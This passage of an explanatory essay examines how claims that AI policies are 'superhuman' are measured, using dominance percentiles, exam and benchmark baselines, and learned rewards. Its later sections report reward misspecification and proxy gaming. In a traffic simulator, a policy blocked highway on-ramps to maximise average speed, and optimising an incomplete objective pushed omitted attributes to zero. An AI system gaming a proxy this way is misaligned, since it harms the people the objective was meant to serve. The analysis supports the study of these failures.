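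Keeping the reference fixed separates the two effects. If the noisy version of post_proc_dp had been compared with the original, noise-free decisions, its percentile could have been at most 16%, because the better noise-free version must dominate any decisions that the noisy version dominates. Reporting the raw measures next to the percentile also helps. Readers can see the method getting worse only because Memarrast and colleagues reported both.

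The relative acceptance rate doesn't solve this problem. When all five people get worse by the same amount, they still dominate each other 25% of the time. The relative rate therefore rises from 2.4 to 4, even though the policy has gotten worse.

Synthetic demonstrations are easy to produce, and the experimenter can control their quality, which is how this effect became visible. But they make "superhuman" a misleading word for the result. Beating 50 runs of a fairness algorithm on census data is evidence that the training method works. It is little evidence that the policy would outperform loan officers or judges, whose errors may not resemble random noise and who may know things about a case that aren't in the data.

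The preprint also contains two figures that are hard to reconcile. On the noise-free Adult data, it reports that the new classifier dominated 96% of the reference decisions on all four measures. For demographic parity alone, which measures how similar the two groups' rates of favourable predictions are, it reports 94%. The classifier can't dominate decisions on all four measures without at least matching them on demographic parity, so the first figure shouldn't be larger than the second. The discrepancy is one set of decisions out of 50 (48 against 47). It may come from different treatment of ties or from separate runs, and it doesn't affect the paper's main conclusion. The same check works on any paper that reports both the joint percentile and the share for each measure.

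### The same skill looks worse on more features

Suppose a policy does at least as well as 90% of the demonstrations on each feature taken separately. If the features are unrelated, it does at least as well on all $K$ of them with probability

$$\gamma = 0.9^K,$$

which is 53% for six features and 12% for twenty. Someone who saw only the 12% might think that the policy was poor.

The calculation also works backwards. If the six features are unrelated, a percentile of 78% corresponds to beating 96% of demonstrations on each feature, and a percentile of 50% to beating 89%. The 28-point gap between the two methods in the cursor experiment would then come from a gap of only 7 points on each feature.

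Features are rarely unrelated, and the relationship can move the percentile a long way. Let $p_k$ be the share of demonstrations that the policy matches or beats on feature $k$. Whatever the relationship between the features, the joint percentile lies within these limits:

$$\max\Big(0,\; 1 - \sum_k (1 - p_k)\Big) \;\le\; \gamma \;\le\; \min_k p_k.$$

The upper limit applies when the policy loses to the same demonstrations on every feature. The lower limit applies when its losses are spread over as many different demonstrations as possible. For a policy that beats 90% on each feature, the possibilities look like this:

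| How losses on different features are related | Percentile with six features | Percentile with twenty features |
|---|---|---|
| Spread over as many demonstrations as possible | 40% | 0% |
| Unrelated | 53% | 12% |
| Moderately related | 68% | 48% |
| All on the same demonstrations | 90% | 90% |

The third row assumes that people's scores follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of features.

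The percentile is higher when the same people are good at everything than when people do well on one feature at the expense of another. In the second case, the policy loses to the fast people on time and to the smooth people on jerk, and both groups lower the percentile.

In the cursor experiment, the six features behaved more like two. Ziebart and colleagues found that their policy trivially dominated every demonstration in the sideways direction. People drift off the straight line to the target, which a computed movement can avoid, so the three sideways features added little difficulty to the test. Ziebart and colleagues also note that a policy with a lower summed squared velocity than a demonstration often has a lower summed squared acceleration too. The test then came down mainly to the trade-off between reaching the target quickly and moving slowly. With two unrelated features, a percentile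 of 78% would correspond to beating 88% of demonstrations on each, rather than the 96% for six.

Comparing percentiles from tasks with different features therefore makes little sense. If a paper reports the share for each feature alongside the joint percentile, the reader can see whether one feature causes most of the losses.

### How many wins are enough

A policy that dominates all 50 demonstrations in a test has a measured percentile of 100%. To find out what this supports, we can ask how low the true percentile could be without making the result very surprising. If the true percentile is $\gamma$ and the 50 trials are independent, the probability of 50 wins is $\gamma^{50}$. Setting this equal to 5% gives

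$$\gamma = 0.05^{1/50} \approx 0.94.$$

Fifty wins out of 50 support a claim of a superhuman percentile of at least about 94%, at the 95% confidence level. As a rule of thumb, $N$ wins without a loss rule out a loss rate higher than about $3/N$. To support a claim of 99%, a policy would need 299 wins in a row. Losses weaken the claim quickly. A policy that wins 48 out of 50 has a measured percentile of 96%, but the result supports a claim of only about 88%.

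These figures assume independent trials, but the 50 sets of decisions in the fairness experiment were not independent because they all came from the same half of the data. Two random halves of the same set of records share about half of their records on average. If Memarrast and colleagues had made 500 splits instead of 50, an unbroken run of wins would have given a bound of 99.4% under the formula, without any new records. The splits show how much the result depends on how the records happen to be divided, but not how the classifier would compare with decisions made by another method or on another population.

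Repeated recordings of the same person cause a similar problem. If each of $m$ recordings per person is a win or a loss, and $\rho$ measures how alike one person's results are, then $n$ recordings carry about as much information about new people as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. When $\rho$ is zero, a person's results are no more alike than those of different people, and every recording counts in full. When $\rho$ is one, the policy beats either all of a person's recordings or none, so each person counts only once.

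The margin of error on the 78% depends on how much the result varied from person to person. If the policy dominated 78 of each person's 100 recordings, $\rho$ is about zero, and the 2,000 recordings give a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. If it dominated every recording by 15 people and 12% of the recordings by the other five, $\rho$ is about 0.85, and the 2,000 recordings are only as informative as about 24 independent ones. The margin of error is then about 17 points, so the policy might dominate anywhere from 61% to 95% of the recordings made by new people. Narrowing this range requires recording more people. Asking the same 20 to perform another 300 tasks would hardly help.

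### Narrow wins and rare disasters

Each demonstration counts as a win or a loss for the policy, however large the difference. The robot-arm policy at (5, 4) ties with demonstration B on time and beats it by one unit of jerk. It beats D by four units of time and five of jerk. Each result counts as one win. A policy can therefore reach a high percentile by beating most people by margins too small to notice.

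A superhuman percentile doesn't measure how badly a policy does on the tasks where it loses to the person, and those losses can matter more than the wins. Suppose a person performs 100 tasks at a cost of 10 each. One policy has a cost of 9 on 90 of the tasks and 11 on the other ten. Another has a cost of 9 on the same 90 tasks but crashes on the other ten, at a cost of 200 each. Both have a superhuman percentile of 90%, but the first has an average cost of 9.2, slightly better than the person's, and the second has an average cost of 28.1, almost three times the person's.

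The mathematical guarantee behind the percentile covers only the demonstrations that the policy dominates, so it doesn't limit how badly the policy does against the others. The average subdominance does reflect the size of those losses. With no margin and a slope of 1, it is 0.1 for the first policy and 19 for the second. Researchers who train with subdominance have already computed it, so they could easily report it with the percentile. For tasks in which a crash is unacceptable, they should also report the worst cases individually, because a rare enough disaster can have little effect on the average.

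A small test may miss such disasters. Fifty wins out of 50 are compatible with a loss rate of almost 6%, and the percentile doesn't show how bad those losses would be.

#### Scores that measure the size of the win

Research on Atari games usually reports human-normalised scores, which do take size into account. The formula is

$$\text{human-normalised score} = 100\% \times \frac{\text{policy's score} - \text{random play's score}}{\text{human's score} - \text{random play's score}}.$$

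On a human-normalised scale, random play scores 0% and the human reference scores 100%. If random play earns 100 points, the human 1,100 and the policy 2,100, the policy scores 200%, because its lead over random play is twice the human's. The score is a ratio, so it can exceed 100%, and it doesn't measure the share of people the policy would beat.

A human-normalised score depends heavily on which human is the reference. T-REX, the reward extrapolation method of Brown and colleagues, averaged 6,869 points in Q*bert. The average novice in their recordings scored 440, and a demonstration from other researchers scored 99,450. If random play scores 100, T-REX's human-normalised score is about 2,000% relative to the average novice and about 7% relative to the stronger demonstration.

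*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) uses expert players as the reference, with scores from an earlier paper. Experts are a more demanding standard, but human performance on each game is still reduced to one number. A policy that scores 95% might lose to every expert or beat nearly half of them, depending on how much the experts' scores vary.

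Averaging scores across games can also mislead. A policy that scores 2,000%, 40% and 40% in three games has an average of 693%, even though it is far below the human in two of them. Blüml and colleagues instead use the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the results and averages the rest. This stops one very high score from dominating the average, but it also drops the games in which the policy does worst. The same researchers found that a policy with a high score in one version of a game can't necessarily cope with a slightly simpler version.

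### Other tests that compare AI with people

Similar problems occur in claims about language models, where the comparison is often with exam candidates or paid participants instead of demonstrators.

#### The bar exam

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reported that GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, the qualifying exam for lawyers in the United States. Eric Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, argued that this figure appeared to be based on candidates who sat the exam in February. Many February candidates have already failed in July, and these repeat takers tend to score lower.

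Martínez kept GPT-4's score the same and changed the group it was compared with. GPT-4 scored below the 69th percentile of candidates in a recent July sitting. He estimated that it was at about the 62nd percentile of people taking the exam for the first time, and the 48th percentile of those who passed. On the essays alone, it was at about the 15th percentile of those who passed.

Each percentile is useful for a different purpose. Someone who wants to know whether the model could pass should compare it with all candidates, or with the pass mark. Someone who wants to compare it with practising lawyers should look at its percentile among people who passed, although the exam covers only part of what lawyers do. GPT-4 is now an old model, but the case matters here because its percentile changed by more than 40 points even though its answers stayed the same.

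#### Predicting what people find appropriate

*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with 555 Americans. Each person rated 50 of 555 everyday situations, such as laughing at a job interview, from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers then averaged the ratings for each situation.

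They then asked GPT-4.5 to estimate these averages. Its estimates were off by 0.68 points on average, a smaller error than any of the 555 people made. People had to choose whole numbers but the model could use decimals, so they also rounded the model's answers. It was still more accurate than 553 of the 555 people.

This percentile counts people, unlike the one in the cursor experiment, and the sample is large. But people's task was to give their own opinions, while the model's was to estimate the average opinion. Suppose half of the participants rate a situation 3 and the other half rate it 7. The average is 5, so every participant differs from it by 2 points, while a program that answers 5 matches it exactly. The program has described the group well, but the participants didn't make a mistake by differing from the average.

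Strimling and colleagues acknowledge the difference. They argue that when people rate appropriateness, they mostly report what they think their society accepts, so each rating is an estimate of a shared standard. That is plausible for norms people largely agree on, and less so where they disagree. They suggest that researchers could settle the matter by asking people to predict the average too. Until someone does, the result supports the claim that GPT-4.5 predicts average opinion very well, but it doesn't establish that the model understands norms better than every participant.

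GPT-4.5 beat 100% of people but still made large errors on individual situations. People rated waving to a friend in one's own room 7.72 on average, while GPT-4.5 estimated 3.02. Claude Sonnet 4 beat 98% of people, but its estimate for reading in class was 5.74 points too low. The models' ranking also depended on the measure. GPT-5's estimates followed the differences between situations slightly more closely than GPT-4.5's, but they were further from the average ratings, so GPT-5 beat 99.1% of people.

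#### ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a benchmark of short computer games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal, and the score depends on how many actions this takes.

The foundation had ten members of the public try each game. For every level, it ranked the people who finished by how many actions they used and took the count of someone near the middle as the baseline, for example the third out of four or five. If the baseline is $h$ actions and a program needs $a$, the program's score on the level is essentially $(h/a)^2$, with a cap on the credit for beating the baseline. A program that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more, and a program can't score above 100% on a game.

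The score is a squared ratio and, like a human-normalised score, can't be read as a percentile. The baseline is also stronger than the typical participant's performance, because it leaves out everyone who failed to finish the level. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it, not that each person could solve every game. On many games, six or more people finished.

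The conditions under which a model plays can matter as much as the baseline. For example, the harness, which is the software that connects a model to a test, can control how much of the game's history the model sees. The ARC Prize Foundation tried a harness that raised the score of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another game.

When it launched the benchmark, the foundation therefore reported official scores without a harness and gave every model the same short prompt. Results that depend on special harnesses went on a separate leaderboard, where developers report their own scores. Scores from the two leaderboards can't be compared directly.

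#### What reviews of human baselines have found

Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that the human baselines behind many superhuman claims are not rigorous or well documented enough to establish how models and people differ, and offer recommendations and a reporting checklist. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, list some shortcomings that such reviews have found: small samples of people who were easy to recruit, different test questions for people and models, and no estimate of uncertainty.

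Romero and colleagues propose using the whole world population as the reference. If a share $p$ of the world's people could answer a question correctly, its difficulty level is

$$L = -\log_B p.$$

With a base $B$ of 10, one person in ten can answer a question at level 1, and one in a thousand can answer a question at level 3. These levels make differences at the top easier to see than percentiles do, because the 99th and 99.9th percentiles look almost the same. They would also give different tests a common reference.

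The estimate of $p$ is the weak point, because nobody has tested a representative sample of the world. Romero and colleagues ask a language model to extrapolate from the people who took a test to everyone else, using age, education and other characteristics. They checked the method by predicting a full sample's results from those of a subgroup, and found small errors for the best versions. But those samples come from existing tests, so the check doesn't show how well the method works for people whom such tests rarely reach. Even with a common scale, one still has to choose a reference group. A hospital that wants to know whether a program reads scans as well as its radiologists gains little from a comparison with the world population.

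### What a superhuman claim should report

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, points out that the phrase "better than the average human" leaves open which humans, which tasks, and what access and effort people had. A superhuman percentile leaves open several more things. A reader can interpret one properly if the paper reports the following:

- How many people took part, how the researchers recruited them, and how skilled and motivated they were. If the demonstrations are synthetic, the paper should say so wherever it uses the word "superhuman".
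- Whether the percentage counts people, recordings or tasks, with a separate result for each person if there are several recordings of each.
- Whether the test used new tasks, new people or both.
- Whether people and the policy had the same goal, information, time, tools and number of attempts.
- Every feature, which direction counts as better, and how ties count.
- The share of demonstrations that the policy matches or beats on each feature, next to the joint percentile.
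- How often one person's demonstration dominates another's on the same features.
- The policy's raw scores and those of the people, so that readers can tell an improved policy from a weakened reference.
- A margin of error that allows for repeated recordings of the same person and for overlapping data.
- The typical size of wins and losses, and a description of the worst losses.
- How many policies the researchers trained, and whether they chose the one they report by looking at its test results.

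Most of these items need no new experiments. Ziebart and colleagues' recordings would be enough to compute a percentile for each person, a share for each feature, and the rate at which people dominate each other. Testing on people outside the original 20 would take more work, but it is the only item that could justify a claim about people in general.

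## How an objective can fit the demonstrations and still be wrong

A percentile can come with every item on that list and still measure the wrong thing. An objective is misspecified if it differs from what people want in a way that changes which behaviour is best. A misspecified objective can still fit all the recorded demonstrations. This can happen because many objectives fit the same behaviour, because the objective leaves out a feature, because the recordings vary too little to determine a feature's weight, or because the objective is accurate for what people did but not for what the policy does.

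### Many objectives fit the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for weights that make the demonstrations look optimal. Setting every weight to zero always works, because if nothing has a cost, every trajectory is optimal. Ziebart and colleagues trace this problem to a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell. The margin in subdominance avoids the problem by making the penalty on each feature 1 instead of zero when all the slopes are zero, so the learner can still do better by finding a policy that outperforms the demonstrators.

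Many rewards still fit the demonstrations after the all-zero reward is ruled out. Brown and colleagues prove that a learned reward can make the expert's policy optimal but give equal returns to two other policies, even when one is far worse than the other. For example, a reward given only for following the expert's exact path to the cup gives nothing to either a movement that stops just short of the cup or one that knocks it over. A learner that can't follow the path exactly then has no reason to prefer stopping short. Having someone rank the three movements would remove this particular ambiguity.

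Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out how much ambiguity remains even with unlimited data. One source of it is potential shaping. Choose any number $\Phi(s)$ for each state, and add

$$\lambda\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$, where $\lambda$ is the discount factor. The robot arm might get a bonus for approaching the cup and lose it again for moving away. Over a whole trajectory these terms cancel, apart from $-\Phi$ of the starting state, which the policy can't influence. The best policy is therefore the same with or without them, and optimal demonstrations can't reveal which reward the demonstrator had.

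This kind of ambiguity is often harmless. Skalse and colleagues show that most sources of data are good enough for computing an optimal policy, provided the policy runs in the environment where the learner got the data. But their results also assume that the learner has the right model of the demonstrator, for example that the demonstrator is optimal. A learner can only outperform a demonstrator who isn't optimal, and to do so it has to treat some of the recorded behaviour as error. The recordings don't show which behaviour is error.

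#### Wants and mistakes

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person with two unknowns. A reward function $R$ represents what the person wants. A planner $p$ turns that reward into a policy and includes all the person's skill, habits and biases. The learner observes only the resulting policy, $p(R) = \pi$.

Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward. The proof is to choose a planner that ignores the reward and always outputs the policy. In the robot-arm example, demonstration D, which scored 9 on time and 9 on jerk, therefore has at least three explanations.

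| What D wanted | How D pursued it | What a helpful policy would do |
|---|---|---|
| Less time and less jerk | Badly | Move faster and more smoothly |
| More time and more jerk | Well | Move more slowly and more abruptly |
| Nothing in particular | Out of habit | Anything |

The second row seems absurd only because we already know what people usually want from a robot arm. Watching D in more situations doesn't help, because the theorem holds even if the learner knows what D would do in every possible state. This makes the problem harder than inferring a perfectly rational person's reward, where a learner could resolve most of the ambiguity by watching the person in enough different environments.

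A preference for simple explanations doesn't single out the sensible one either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes an explanation. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so one whose planner just reproduces it is close to the shortest possible. Reversing both the reward and the planner, as in the second row, takes only a few more symbols than the sensible explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these results semi-formal because the length of a program depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest.

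If every reward is possible, then any policy the learner adopts will, under some reward, fall short of the best policy by at least half of the largest possible shortfall. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the learner needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about what people want or how they err that nobody can derive from observation alone.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) contains an example where a wrong assumption leads to a bad policy even with unlimited data. We can think of its three states as waiting at home, standing in a queue and receiving a payment. Each step at home earns 0, each step in the queue earns −1, and receiving the payment earns 10. Suppose an attempt to join the queue succeeds half the time. The best policy repeatedly joins the queue, collects the payment and goes home, earning an average of 2.25 per step.

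Now suppose that people compare the states by their long-run prospects. They rate the queue 4.5 above home, because it leads to the payment, and the payment 7.75 above home. A learner that mistakes these ratings for immediate rewards will calculate that going round the cycle earns about 3.1 per step and that standing in the queue forever earns 4.5. It therefore learns to stay in the queue, where the true reward averages −1 per step, even though the learned reward agrees with every comparison people made.

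### A feature is missing

The dominance guarantee covers any non-negative weights on the listed features. Suppose that people also care about a quantity $g$ that nobody measures, and give it a weight $v$. The true cost is then

$$C(\xi) = \sum_k w_k f_k(\xi) + v\,g(\xi),$$

and the policy's cost minus a demonstration's cost is

$$C(\xi) - C(\tilde\xi) = \underbrace{\sum_k w_k\big(f_k(\xi) - f_k(\tilde\xi)\big)}_{\text{at most zero if } \xi \text{ dominates } \tilde\xi} + \; v\big(g(\xi) - g(\tilde\xi)\big).$$

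Dominance limits only the first part, so the second can be as large as $v$ and $g$ allow. The policy is better for the demonstrator only if its lead on the measured features makes up for any extra $g$.

Suppose a glass vase stands near the cup in the robot-arm example. All five people steered around it and had no near misses. The policy that scores 5 on time and 4 on jerk takes a shorter route and has two near misses. It dominates B, D and E on time and jerk alone, so its superhuman percentile is 60%. If near misses count as a third cost feature, it dominates nobody and its percentile falls to 0%. The five people tie on near misses, so they still dominate each other as often as before, and the policy's relative acceptance rate falls from 2.4 to 0.

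A percentile of 0% means only that for each person there are some weights that make the policy worse. If time and jerk each have a weight of 1, the policy's cost is $9 + 2v$, and it loses to people in this order as near misses become more important:

| Demonstration | Cost | The policy is worse if $v$ is above |
|---|---|---|
| B | 10 | 0.5 |
| C | 11 | 1 |
| A | 13 | 2 |
| E | 14 | 2.5 |
| D | 18 | 4.5 |

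If a near miss is as bad as five extra units of time, the policy is worse than all five people, including D, who was slow and jerky but stayed well clear of the vase.

Omitting near misses can also reverse the order of two policies. Suppose a more careful policy scores 6 on time and 5 on jerk and has no near misses. On the two measured features it dominates only D and E, so its percentile is 40% and the careless policy looks better. When near misses are included, the careful policy stays at 40% and the careless one falls to 0%.

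When the list of features omits the reason people take care, their care looks like inefficiency, as it did when people steered their cursor around the menu. A high percentile may therefore come partly from the missing feature.

#### Optimising an incomplete list

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens when a system keeps optimising an incomplete objective. In the paper's model, people want more of each of several attributes of the world, but the attributes compete for limited resources. The system's objective covers only some of these attributes.

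They prove that if the optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the objective ends up at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the system could still improve its score by lowering a missing attribute slightly and using the freed resources to raise one that the objective includes.

Their example is a content recommendation system whose designer cares equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but includes only the first two in the objective. Limited attention and screen space keep the sum of the squared attributes at or below 100. Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero, that the system uses all the available resources, and that the two included attributes stay equal to each other, as do the two omitted ones.

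| Stage | Each listed attribute | Each missing attribute | Score on the objective | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.0 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 18.8 |
| Best balance | 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimizing the incomplete objective helps at first because the system initially neglected the attributes that objective lists. Past the best balance, each further gain in the score loses more value than it adds.

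Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also find that this harm can be unlimited only if gains elsewhere can't make up for an unlimited loss in one attribute. If that holds and a missing attribute can fall far enough, optimising the incomplete objective eventually pushes the true total below any given level. The argument depends on attributes competing for resources, so a missing attribute does much less damage if the policy gains nothing by making it worse.

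Training directly on subdominance applies less pressure than this, because the policy gains nothing by beating a demonstration by more than the margin. But the pressure remains as long as some demonstrations are hard to beat. For example, the policy at (5, 4) can still lower its penalty against A by moving faster, even if that takes it closer to the vase. Ziebart and colleagues' 2022 algorithm applies the full pressure, because it computes the optimal trajectory for the current weights.

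### The recordings don't determine a weight

Even with near misses on the list, a learner can't work out from these recordings how much they matter. All five people had zero near misses, so each recording's cost is the same whatever the value of $v$. This problem is likely to be common with disasters, since recordings of competent people contain few of them.

A learner can learn something from what people chose not to do. If B could have made the policy's movement and didn't, then with equal weights on time and jerk, $v$ must be at least 0.5 for B. But this inference assumes that B knew about the shorter route and could have followed it safely, which is again an assumption about B's skill.

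The same difficulty arises when two features always move together. Suppose that in every recording the second feature is exactly twice the first. Then

$$w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 = (w_1 + 2w_2)\,f_1,$$

so the data can determine only the sum $w_1 + 2w_2$. The weights (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2) fit equally well. Knowing that both weights are non-negative narrows the range but doesn't pick one.

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives an example from CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to collect a coin. The coin is always on the right, so a program can learn to run to the right instead of to get the coin. Both goals produce the same behaviour until somebody moves the coin. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied rewards learned from people's preferences and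 found that noise in the preferences and features with no causal role in the task both made such mistakes worse.

#### The weights in the cursor experiment

In the mouse-pointing experiment, Ziebart and colleagues trained a policy for dominance by minimising subdominance. They report that this method gave very little weight to acceleration along the line to the target, because beating people on velocity usually meant beating them on acceleration too. The maximum-entropy method gave the same feature a large weight.

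The weights on sideways position were also left largely unfitted, because any positive weight, however small, was enough to dominate every demonstration in that direction. The maximum-entropy method did fit these weights, because it is designed to reproduce how people's movements varied.

These small weights are enough to make a cursor dominate people on a mouse-pointing task, which is all the training required, so they aren't evidence that people don't mind abrupt or crooked movements. The same weights may not be enough under different dynamics, meaning different rules for how actions move the system from one state to the next.

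Suppose an engineer reuses the weights on a machine where the best available choices are two movements that each cover eight units in six steps. Both start and end at rest.

| | Distance covered in each step | Summed squared position | Summed squared velocity | Summed squared acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle movement | 1, 1, 2, 2, 1, 1 | 106 | 12 | 4 |
| Abrupt movement | 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2 | 90 | 12 | 10 |

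Velocity no longer separates a gentle movement from an abrupt one. With no weight on acceleration, the abrupt movement always scores better because it gets closer to the target sooner. If position and acceleration had weights of 1 and 3, the gentle movement would score better. The mouse recordings could be compatible with either set of weights, and the choice made no difference for the mouse.

Skalse and colleagues prove a more general version of this result. Suppose pushing a cup along a shelf leaves it upright half the time and tips it over the other half. The true reward is 10 for upright and −10 for tipped over, which averages zero. A learned reward with the two values swapped also averages zero, so it leads to the same behaviour. On a new shelf where the cup always tips over, the true reward for pushing is −10 and the learned reward is 10. Skalse and colleagues show that when the data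 reveal only such averages, the learned reward is essentially unconstrained wherever the dynamics have changed. A result this strong requires that the reward can depend on the state that follows an action.

### Right where people went, wrong where the policy goes

Suppose a learned reward is correct in every situation except one, where it is too high by 10. The demonstrators are in that situation 0.1% of the time, so the reward's average error over the demonstrations is only 0.01. If the trained policy spends half its time there, the reward's average error over the policy's behavior is 5.

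In general, let $\mu_{\text{people}}(x)$ and $\mu_\pi(x)$ be the shares of time that people and the policy spend in situation $x$, and let $e(x)$ be the error of the learned reward there. As long as the policy only enters situations that people entered at least occasionally,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\big[|e(x)|\big] \;\le\; \max_x \frac{\mu_\pi(x)}{\mu_{\text{people}}(x)} \;\times\; \mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{people}}}\big[|e(x)|\big].$$

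In this example the largest ratio is 500, and 500 times 0.01 is 5. A low average error on the demonstrations therefore guarantees little if the policy can enter situations that people rarely entered. If it enters one that people never entered, the demonstrations don't limit the error at all.

Optimisation also makes the policy likely to go to such places, because it favours high learned reward, including overestimates. Developers who train language models on learned rewards often penalise the policy for moving away from a reference policy. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) describes how the best policy under such a penalty multiplies the reference policy's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with the learned reward. If the penalty has a strength of 1 and the reward model overrates an output by 5, the probability of that output relative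 to an equally good, correctly rated one rises by a factor of $e^5$, or about 148.

Collecting more data of the same kind may not help. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that a reward fitted to the outputs of an early policy generally stops being the best fit as the policy changes. Training can then produce the wrong policy even with unlimited comparisons of the early outputs.

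#### Blocking the on-ramp

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The true goal is to keep total commuting time low, and the objective, or proxy, is average speed. When the self-driving cars drive like people, the proxy matches the goal well because faster traffic shortens commutes.

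A policy trained to maximise average speed learned to block the on-ramps to a highway. Cars on the highway moved freely, while those stuck on the ramps had arbitrarily long commutes. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so records of their driving would not show that average speed fails as a proxy in that situation. On the true reward, the policy did about 25 times worse than the human-like driving it started from.

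A proxy can cause this kind of harm even if it is a good guide at the start. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues explain this geometrically in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Suppose a policy can produce amounts $x$ and $y$ of two good things, with $x + y \le 3$. The true reward is $x + 2y$ and the proxy is $2x + y$. From (0, 0), the quickest way to raise the proxy is to add two units of $x$ for each unit of $y$. This also raises the true reward, which reaches 4 at (2, 1). The policy has then reached the limit and can raise the proxy only by replacing $y$ with $x$. Moving to (3, 0) raises the proxy from 5 to 6 but lowers the true reward from 4 to 3.

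Karwowski and colleagues found a rise followed by a fall in 19.3% of their experiments, which used small artificial environments and randomly generated rewards. The share in practical tasks could be quite different, but the result suggests the pattern is neither rare nor inevitable.

#### How far beyond people is too far

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a limit on the damage. Their theorem compares a policy $\pi$ with a base policy, which could be a clone of the human demonstrators. Let $r$ be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward in the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Measure both rewards in standard deviations under the base policy. Then

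$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1 - r^2)\,\chi^2}\right), \qquad \chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\!\left[\frac{\mu_\pi}{\mu_{\text{base}}} - 1\right].$$

The quantity $\chi^2$ measures how differently the two policies spend their time. It is zero if they behave identically and large if $\pi$ spends much of its time in situations the base policy rarely reaches. With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 2 standard deviations and a $\chi^2$ of 9, the true gain is at least 0.25 standard deviations. The policy that spent half its time in a situation where people spent 0.1% has a $\chi^2$ of about 249, so at the same correlation it would need a proxy gain of almost 9.5 standard deviations for the theorem to guarantee any improvement.

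A comparison of two policies should cover the states they reach as well as the actions they take at each step. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, Laidlaw and colleagues show a policy that usually gave only slightly less insulin than the base policy, but the small differences added up, and the patient's glucose levels went far outside the healthy range.

A policy that spends its time exactly as people do earns the same reward, so it has to behave differently to do better. Sometimes it can do this by choosing among things that people already do. For example, if people use five equally common routes that don't overlap, a policy that always takes the best one has a $\chi^2$ of 4. But to do better than the best recording, it usually has to do something that isn't in the recordings. The theorem doesn't apply to behaviour that the base policy never produces, and the recordings also constrain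 the objective least for such behaviour.

Extrapolation can still work. The reward that T-REX learned for the simulated robot Hopper remained useful well outside the recorded range, but its fit to the demonstrations couldn't have shown this in advance. The fit also can't show whether Brown and colleagues' condition for beating the demonstrator holds, because that condition depends on the largest reward error, which may be in a state that nobody visited.

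### What dominance avoids and what it doesn't

Advocates of dominance can reply that much of this criticism concerns methods that try to recover what people want. The dominance guarantee holds for all non-negative weights, so nobody needs to know the true ones. The small weight on acceleration in the cursor experiment was a setting that produced a better movement than people's own, not an estimate of how much they care about acceleration. The later methods of Memarrast and colleagues and of Shah and colleagues don't learn such weights.

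The reply answers the first problem, that many objectives fit the same behaviour, because dominating D doesn't require explaining D's performance. This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. The engineer supplies the normative assumption the theorem requires by declaring that less time and less jerk are better, which rules out the explanation that D wanted more of both.

The reply fails completely when the objective is missing a feature. The derivation above never used the learned weights, so training without them does not change the result. If near misses are not a listed feature, a policy can dominate every demonstration on the listed features and still have any number of them.

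When the recordings don't determine a weight, comparing the policy with people who have demonstrated the task on the new machine can reveal the problem. If acceleration is on the list, an abrupt policy does worse on it than every gentler person, so its percentile falls. If the engineer only carries over the weights from the old machine, there is no such comparison. Checking for dominance also doesn't help if the list contains a stand-in for what people care about, such as distance to the right-hand edge instead of the coin.

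The reply is also partly right about policies that behave outside the range of the demonstrations. The features are measured from the policy's own trajectory, not extrapolated from human behaviour, so the guarantee holds however unusual the trajectory is. That advantage disappears if the features are learned from demonstrations, as in one version of MinSubFI, because a learned feature, like a learned reward, can be wrong in new situations.

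A feature's sign can also be wrong outside the recorded range. The fastest of the five people took 4 units of time to reach the cup. Between 4 and 9 units, less time may be better for everyone, but an arm that arrives in half a unit might frighten the person sitting next to it. The recordings could not show this, because nobody moved that fast.

The traffic example combines several of these problems. If slowness were the only cost feature, the policy that blocked the on-ramps would beat human-like driving on it and could earn a high superhuman percentile. Including commuting time as well would reveal the flaw. But the two measures rise and fall together in ordinary driving, so an engineer who looked only at recordings of human drivers might reasonably decide that one was enough.

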